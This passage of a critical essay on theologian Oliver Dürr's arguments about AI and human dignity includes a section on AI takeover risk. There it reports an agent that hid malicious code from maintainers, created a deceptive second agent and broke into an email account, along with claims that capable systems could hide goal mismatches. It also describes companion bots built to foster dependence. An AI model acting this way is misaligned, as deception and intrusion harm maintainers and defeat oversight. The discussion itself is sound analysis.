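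Hunger is also a convenient example for Dürr because it is a bodily feeling. The comparison with rain doesn't work for arithmetic, since a simulated addition gives a real sum. Some words seem closer to arithmetic than to hunger. Many people who can't tell an elm from a beech still talk about elms, because they rely on others who know the difference. People blind from birth use colour words sensibly. These speakers all have bodies, but their use of such words depends little on their own bodily contact with what the words refer to.

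### Meaning from text

Fuchs, an adviser to the network and one of Dürr's main philosophical sources, takes a more moderate position. In 2023, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argued that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use and that language models can capture the statistics of those patterns, though they still denied that the models have minds. Their view is easier to defend than the timetable comparison because it explains why the models do so well.

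Later work also raises problems for the theory behind Dürr's argument. According to Vidal (2025), the enactive approach tends to treat language as marginal, and its supporters still lack a coherent account of how words get their content. Vidal adds that critics of the older, representational psychology struggle to explain how people talk about things beyond sensory experience. These problems bear on Dürr's premise that the holistic-enactivist theory is better. The last one is especially relevant to a theologian, whose work involves talking about God.

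Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, discuss the "symbol grounding problem", the question of how the symbols inside a computer could connect with the world and whether they need to. They trace the problem to the view of the mind as a computer that processes symbols. Dürr rejects that view, so he can't simply adopt the demand for grounding that came with it. He demands a living body, and he has to defend that requirement with other arguments.

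Both works concern what meaning is. They do not settle how well language models perform, and neither shows that the models understand what they write. An essay for a general audience, IAI's *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, goes further and treats the success of language models as a discovery about language. The author imagines tablets in an unknown script, on which the text on the left is enough to predict the text on the right. This would be remarkable, but a reader could still ask what the symbols mean. Such patterns are therefore compatible with Dürr's view.

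Another criticism concerns the motives of scholars like Dürr. According to *Computation and its Connotations*, on the blog deontologistics, the writer Weatherby accuses the humanities of "remainder humanism", in which scholars draw a supposedly bright line between human and machine and then keep moving it.

Dürr has a good answer, because he draws his line at the living body, and it stays there however well machines perform. But the fact that AI isn't alive is little help in predicting whether it will be able to do things like translate a novel or replace a teacher.

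### The Vienna questionnaire

In *Who Believes in Homo Deus?* (2024), Spiekermann tried to measure how many people hold the beliefs that worry the network. She is the article's sole author, though Dürr helped edit the journal issue in which it appeared.

Spiekermann started from three kinds of ideas about the human future, liberal, dystopic and radical, then built a questionnaire and tested it statistically on 300 Germans and Austrians. Their answers better fitted four outlooks, which she calls critical conservative, transhuman, tech-liberal and radical political. About two-thirds of this educated sample held the critical conservative view of humanity. Only 20 percent shared transhuman ideas, which often go with a view of humans as computers. This group was mostly young men with what she calls "introvert self-comparison traits".

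Twenty percent of a sample of 300 is about 60 people, too few for firm conclusions about who holds these views. Even with perfectly random sampling, the true share could easily be four or five points higher or lower. WU Vienna planned to repeat the survey in a global comparison, which would help because attitudes in Austria may not resemble those in California or China.

The result fits poorly with the network's thesis that the computer picture is the "dominant frame of mind of today". In *Why Harari might not be the best political advisor you can pick*, Spiekermann (2022) called transhumanism "a heavily funded and globally shared ideology" that has sunk into collective consciousness. Two years later, her survey found that most respondents preferred a different view.

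Dürr could reply that the computer picture works through half-conscious assumptions, which people may reject when asked about them in a questionnaire. He could also say that the people who build AI matter more than the average Austrian. Either may be right, but he would need evidence, such as a survey of engineers or a study of how people talk about their own minds.

### Inclusive humanism and the Trinity

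Dürr also wants to offer an alternative he calls "inclusive humanism". Segessenmann and colleagues describe it as a humanism open to religious and spiritual outlooks and to people who have neither. They think religious and secular people in the West have common ground because both now argue about what really matters by arguing about what a human being is. They also say that valuing people should lead to valuing animals and the rest of the living world.

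This gives non-believers more room than *Homo Novus* did, which hardly mentioned secular humanists alongside the nihilists and the Christians. But the agreement is limited, because an atheist and a Catholic can both say that a person is more than a computer and still disagree about what the "more" is. Grey and colleagues want to see human beings "against a transcendent horizon", which many secular humanists would not accept.

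Dürr is openly Christian again in his work with Johannes Hoff, a systematic theologian at Innsbruck. In his January 2024 publication list, Dürr announced a journal issue with Hoff on technology and the Trinity, the Christian doctrine that the one God is Father, Son and Holy Spirit. It appeared in the *Zeitschrift für Theologie und Philosophie* on 1 March 2025, with an introduction by Dürr and Hoff, *Editorial* (2025).

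In the main essay, *Umrisse einer trinitarischen Technikanthropologie* ("outlines of a trinitarian anthropology of technology"), Hoff and Dürr (2025) ask how people can design and use technology so that it really enriches their lives. They begin with the body, through which people encounter the world. A blind person feels the pavement at the tip of the cane, so the cane has become part of how they perceive. Writing has changed people more deeply, because it supports and supplements their memory.

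Hoff and Dürr then develop Augustine's idea that the human mind's memory, understanding and will form an image of the Trinity. For them, this shows that human beings live in time and in relationships. In their view, media technologies can inspire or drain people, depending on the surrounding cultural and spiritual practices.

A reader can accept the points about the cane and about writing without believing in the Trinity. Hoff and Dürr allow this, and name Michel Foucault's work on practices of self-care, which drew on the Stoics, as a good example of another approach. They insist only that no approach is neutral about values. Their position is fair, but it makes the Trinity one framework among several, and a designer who doesn't share their faith would need to know what practical difference the Trinity makes.

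The issue also contains responses to their proposal. Steinmann (2025), in *Existential Absolutism*, suggests five additions, among them a "culture of revelation" that extends into poetry. Helmus (2025), in *Autonomie ist keine Autarkie* ("autonomy is not self-sufficiency"), is more critical. People often appeal to autonomy to justify the technical transformation of human beings, and Helmus sees the same concept as both central to a trinitarian approach and the point where that approach is open to criticism. Hoff and Dürr treat freedom as a matter of degree, which people have to cultivate, and they point out that advertisers can produce the feeling of having chosen freely. A defender of autonomy can accept this and still ask who decides whether a person has cultivated enough freedom to choose a technology for herself.

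Dürr's academic work since the start of 2024 includes this essay and the article on prostheses, which both deal more with technology and the body than with AI systems. The argument about language models therefore still rests mainly on the two 2023 papers.

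## The End of Humanity and his public statements on AI

In July 2024 Dürr and his colleagues took their criticism of the computer picture to the cinema with *The End of Humanity*, a 57-minute documentary in English from the Swiss production company Schwarzfalter. Dürr and Spiekermann initiated the film together with the company, according to *Hey, AI, we need to talk!* (2024), an interview on the website of the Bern University of Applied Sciences.

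BFH calls Dürr the director of *The End of Humanity*, and the McDonald Centre describes him as a "film director". But the catalogue entry from the promotion agency Swiss Films lists Andreas Duerr and Jan-Marc Furer as the directors. It credits Oliver Dürr, who trained in music production, as co-writer and sound designer.

The film starts from talk of AI and humanoid robots taking over, and from the idea, which its makers attribute to the technology elite, that people must merge with machines to remain useful. Experts from fields including neuroscience and theology discuss what makes someone human. They conclude that technological progress should serve people and is not an end in itself. Part of the film takes place at Einsiedeln Abbey, where Dürr and other scholars held a colloquium on whether human nature exists. Agnostics, atheists and people of other religions also appear.

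The organisers also write in the University of Fribourg's *Screening of "The End of Humanity"* (2024) that a gloomy view of people as inefficient and replaceable has become mainstream, and that it leads towards a future with little trust and weak democracies. The claim that this view is mainstream again fits badly with Spiekermann's survey.

The film premiered in Zurich on 16 July 2024. According to URPP Digital Religion(s)'s *Film premiere & discussion on AI Appreciation Day in Zurich* (2024), Dürr, Schlag and Spiekermann hosted the event. Grey and Singler sat on the panel with Konstantinos Karachalios, a former director at the standards body of the engineers' association IEEE. Most of these people already worked with Dürr. By November 2024, by his count, over 60 institutions in more than 20 countries, including Turkey, Nigeria and India, had shown the film, and he had just returned from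 screenings at MIT, Yale and Columbia. His figures don't include audience sizes.

The local newspaper Bieler Tagblatt found some of the methods in *The End of Humanity* unintentionally funny, which it attributed to the small budget, but thought the film's questions were deep and relevant. Lift-Off Global Network lists the film as a nominee for best feature documentary.

Marie-Therese Mäder, a scholar of media and religion who was due to discuss the film with Dürr in Biel, was more critical. She told BFH that the media professionals she knew were enthusiastic about AI, and that she wanted to know what was so fascinating about a dystopian view of it. She thought utopias and dystopias both distracted from questions that need answers now, such as what data AI systems may collect and what people may do with deepfakes of the dead.

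Dürr would agree with much of this, because he thinks the urgent problems are practical ones. He means to question the dystopia, but the film is called *The End of Humanity* and opens with the question of whether AI could take over, so viewers could easily mistake it for a prophecy.

### The dispute with Harari

The historian Yuval Noah Harari was not available for the film but features prominently in it. In an interview with Tobias Graden of the Bieler Tagblatt on 22 November 2024, the day of the Biel screening, Dürr supported Harari's warnings about what AI could do to societies and to trust between people, but objected to his idea that a human being is an algorithm. If that were so, Dürr argued, people would become worthless as soon as something else processed information more efficiently.

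Dürr replies that only someone who thinks humans are nothing but algorithms can conclude that more powerful algorithms make people superfluous. In his view, a person's worth does not lie in their functions.

This is right if "superfluous" means "worthless", but the word can also mean that employers no longer need someone. Cars made horses superfluous for transport without anyone having to believe that horses were engines. Likewise, a devout Christian could expect AI to do most paid work. In *Homo Deus*, Harari mostly predicts superfluity in this second sense. He expects people to lose their economic and military usefulness, and political and economic systems to value them less as a result. Insisting that people have worth does not refute a forecast that institutions will ignore it.

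Dürr has a good argument against tying a person's worth to performance. He asks whether someone who isn't intelligent or can't work is worthless. Hardly anyone would say yes, so most people already believe that worth has some other basis.

Dürr is less clear about what that basis is. He calls human dignity a cultural achievement, and even a cultural invention, though one with substance. This is close to Harari's view that dignity is a fiction, perhaps closer than Dürr would like. As a theologian, he adds that God created and wanted every person. He suggests that people who don't believe this see their fragile existence in a vast universe as a gift. But a gift normally comes from someone, so this may not help an atheist much.

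Graden also suggested to him that if God made human beings, God might intend them to become godlike through AI. Dürr answered that when Christians speak of becoming like God, they mean becoming more patient, humble and devoted, not processing information faster. He doesn't think an AI could be virtuous on anyone's behalf.

### Surveillance, democracy and ownership

Dürr sees technology as having the potential for good or harm, depending on whether, for example, a good doctor or a dictator uses it. When Graden pointed out that these systems have owners with aims, Dürr agreed that the West also tends to use technology for control, though less systematically than China. His examples were Amazon's use of algorithms to rate and speed up its workers, police software in Los Angeles that estimates how dangerous a person is, and marketing designed to capture attention. Amazon's customers get their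 parcels sooner, but he called the effect on working conditions catastrophic.

Dürr finds China's social credit system interesting because it addresses the real problem of how people can overcome evil and cultivate good, but he doubts that a technical system can solve it. He says AI reproduces human faults such as racism on a larger scale, so people have to work on their humanity as well as their machines.

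Dürr's best political point is that it would be undemocratic to use AI to "optimise away" the slow process of democracy. People with different backgrounds and aims have to come to some understanding with one another, and he thinks they want this to be slow because it lets them reach a compromise most of them can accept.

Graden objected that democracy is also about power, and that an AI-guided system might help with climate change by overriding special interests. Dürr asked whether it was desirable to manipulate people's will for a higher goal. Graden asked whether religions don't do exactly that. Dürr replied that religions point to something worth pursuing, while technocrats are a small group of experts who impose their programme on everybody else.

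This is too kind to religion. Churches have imposed a great deal, and Dürr accepted earlier in the interview that Christianity has served as an instrument of rule. He could have answered the climate question more simply by saying that voters can remove a government that gets climate policy wrong, but may not be able to remove a system built to override them.

### Could AI take over?

At the start of the interview, Dürr described two camps. One expects AI to become faster and more intelligent than people, run by itself and pursue its own goals. The other dismisses this as science fiction and points to the problems of the AI already in use. Graden then mentioned that the film opens with the question of a takeover. Dürr called such stories problematic because they claim that technology could make people superfluous, and said they were based on a problematic image of the human being.

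Dürr's answer does not address the fear he had just described, of AI that pursues its own goals. Someone can have that fear whatever their image of the human. His answer does apply to stories in which machines replace people because people are inferior algorithms, since those stories depend on an image of the human that he has good reason to attack.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on people's ratings of its answers, set out this fear at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems with goals would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

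His reasons concern how AI systems are trained. Developers can't write down everything they want from a system, so they reward it for results that score well. But a system that pursues high scores doesn't necessarily want to help. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports a similar warning from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that being intelligent is very different from wanting what people want. While a system is weak, its developers can notice and correct a mismatch between its goals and theirs, but a much more capable system could hide the mismatch or prevent them from correcting it.

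Christiano gave an example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. To complete a task, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the human maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. It also broke into a maintainer's email account.

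This argument doesn't assume that people are algorithms or that machines are worth more than people. Christiano calls a takeover terrible because many people might die and because humanity would lose its self-determination. His probabilities are one expert's judgement. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he also gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. A reader may well think these numbers are too high, but to show this she would have to discuss the systems and how developers train them, and a better account of the human being wouldn't help her.

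Dürr comes closest to a reply in his essay *Here's why AI needs a theology of tech*, which dates from the time of GPT-4. He writes, much as in the paper on deep learning, that only living humans really have goals, while computers have "only unproblematic states they are in". But the agent in Christiano's example broke into the email account whether or not it had goals in Dürr's sense.

Dürr also suspects in the essay that grand claims about AI are marketing. He traces the habit to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and, according to Dürr, preferred it to "complex information processing" because it sounded more fundable. Companies do gain when their products seem powerful, and Christiano has recently joined OpenAI's board. But Christiano wants the laboratories to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, which seems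 unlikely to be marketing.

Dürr's remaining objection is that excitement about autonomous machines leads people to neglect the real social, political and economic problems. This is a fair worry about priorities, and its weight depends on how likely a takeover is.

### The forecasts of 2024

Dürr told Graden that another great leap in AI was not currently in sight. He said developers had already used up the data on the internet, and a significant improvement would take another huge quantity of good data, a lot of energy and probably global stability. He thought artificial employees that could find and solve problems independently would change things fundamentally, but that the industry was still far from building them because AI could only do very specific tasks. He said the promise of such employees might turn out to be mere marketing.

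Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point the same month, telling Reuters that the gains from scaling up the basic training on text had levelled off. But developers had another method, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI had released an early model trained this way, o1-preview, two months before Dürr's interview.

The leap came within two years. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. The Lean community blog's *Lean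 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

Proving one conjecture is a specific task, but mathematicians had failed at it for more than 160 years, and Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes letters and software.

Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, so it is weaker evidence about AI workers that need no help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, in the company's own research, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The results were very uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. OpenAI still calls humans central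 to AI development.

Dürr's estimate of "far off" has held up poorly. The agent does far more than he expected, and its success rate had doubled in seven months, but it still fails at more than half of such tasks, so it is not yet the independent employee he had in mind. He was right that progress would continue to take a lot of human work.

Dürr's argument about dignity still holds despite the failed forecasts. If people's worth doesn't depend on what they can do, it doesn't matter how much a machine can do. Someone who valued mathematicians only for proving things no machine could prove would have had to reconsider in November 2026, but Dürr would not. He might have done better to leave the forecasts out of the interview, because readers who see them fail may assume the argument about dignity fails too.

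### A talk to the Protestant churches

On 16 April 2026 Dürr spoke to the ethics advisory board of the Communion of Protestant Churches in Europe (CPCE). CPCE's *AI, Responsibility, and the Church's Role in Protecting Human Relationships* (2026) reports that he used the saying "A fool with a tool is still a fool" and praised the practical uses of AI. He then told the board that statistical models that analyse a lot of data and produce plausible answers are behind both the companies' promises and the fear of a takeover.

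That short description of a chatbot is reasonable, but it does little to answer the fear. Claude is also a statistical model, and it has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and has broken into an email account.

The talk was more convincing on companion bots, the chatbots that people use as friends or partners. Some companies depend on them for revenue, so they have a reason to keep young users attached, which can lead to manipulation and emotional dependence. This criticism holds whether or not machines understand anything. If a lonely fifteen-year-old stays up all night because a company has designed its bot to be hard to leave, learning that the bot has no feelings doesn't help her. Dürr's view of the living body adds to the criticism, because it implies that the bot can't return the deep affection she may feel for it.

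Dürr wants the churches to speak up for people. That includes arguing for an ethical use of AI, asking what it means to be human, replacing fear with understanding, and standing up for the marginalised. These aims are broad, and a church acting on them would still have to decide which rules for companion bots to support. The CPCE plans to use his ideas in a publication and a Lenten campaign.

Kathpress' *Schweizer Kirchen legen "Zehn Gebote" zum Umgang mit KI vor* reports that several Swiss churches and Christian associations jointly issued ten ethical guidelines on AI in October 2026. Charles Morerod, president of the Swiss Catholic bishops' conference, said that anyone who talks about AI is always also talking about the human being, which is similar to Dürr's own view.

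### A theology of technology and an oath for engineers

In his essay Dürr also explains what theologians could contribute to the development of AI. As in his essay with Hoff, he starts by asking how technology can make people's lives better, a question that doesn't require theology. He writes that technology always affects its users, so anyone who designs an AI system also designs how people will have to adapt to it. For instance, a job applicant who knows that software will read her CV first will write it for the software.

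Dürr thinks plural societies have to agree on the goals and values that should guide technology. Theology adds belief in God and a sober view of human beings as creative but also sinful and broken. A historian could recommend the same caution without mentioning sin, but the doctrine of sin is still a good reason to distrust any plan that depends on the people who build AI being good.

It is a little surprising, then, that Dürr has joined a project to write an oath for them. He belongs to the core group of the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), which Oxford's Ian Ramsey Centre for Science and Religion hosts and the John Templeton Foundation funds. Oxford academics Mark Harris, Joshua Hordern and Lyndon Drake lead it. They want to build a network of scientists, engineers and religious thinkers who take seriously what it is like to work on AI, including the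 conflicts of conscience.

OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* contains the oath, which engineers can swear in the presence of God or in the light of truth and their own conscience. They promise to bring optimism and caution to their work, honour human dignity, make their work governable, describe it honestly, build with restraint and support dignified human work.

The open letter serves as a preamble, and people can sign it separately. Signatories welcome the ways AI can help people understand things and live better, and regret its use to erode attention, misuse data and displace dignified work. They hold that intelligence does not give artificial systems the same moral worth as humans. This fits Dürr's view that worth does not come from performance, but it leaves open whether an AI could have moral worth for another reason, such as a capacity to suffer.

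It is unclear how much of this Dürr wrote. According to OCTAI's *Methodology*, a group of Christian academics began the work after engineers had shown interest. The oath then came out of a year of round tables, and people from industry helped to revise it. OCTAI's *Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners* lists Dürr among the core team and the workshop participants, but names only Drake and Jakob Zeitler as contributors on GitHub, where OCTAI keeps the text. The letter contains the line "the tools we form in turn form us", which sounds like his essay, but media theorists made the same point in the 1960s, so the resemblance doesn't prove who wrote it.

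The promise to make one's work governable matters most for the takeover question. An engineer who took it seriously would have reason to object if her company wanted to release a model that evaded its monitors, whatever she thought about the nature of human beings. The oath would also give an engineer at a companion-bot company grounds to object to a design that exploits lonely teenagers.

OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI* gives neither of them guidance on what to do if the company went ahead. Its signatories say only that they will use wisdom in voicing their conscience, and acknowledge that some people have much less power to speak out than others. An engineer who breaks the Oxford oath faces no penalty like the loss of licence that a doctor risks by breaking the rules of her profession. In May 2026 the letter had 97 confirmed signatories, very few compared with the number of people who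 work on AI.
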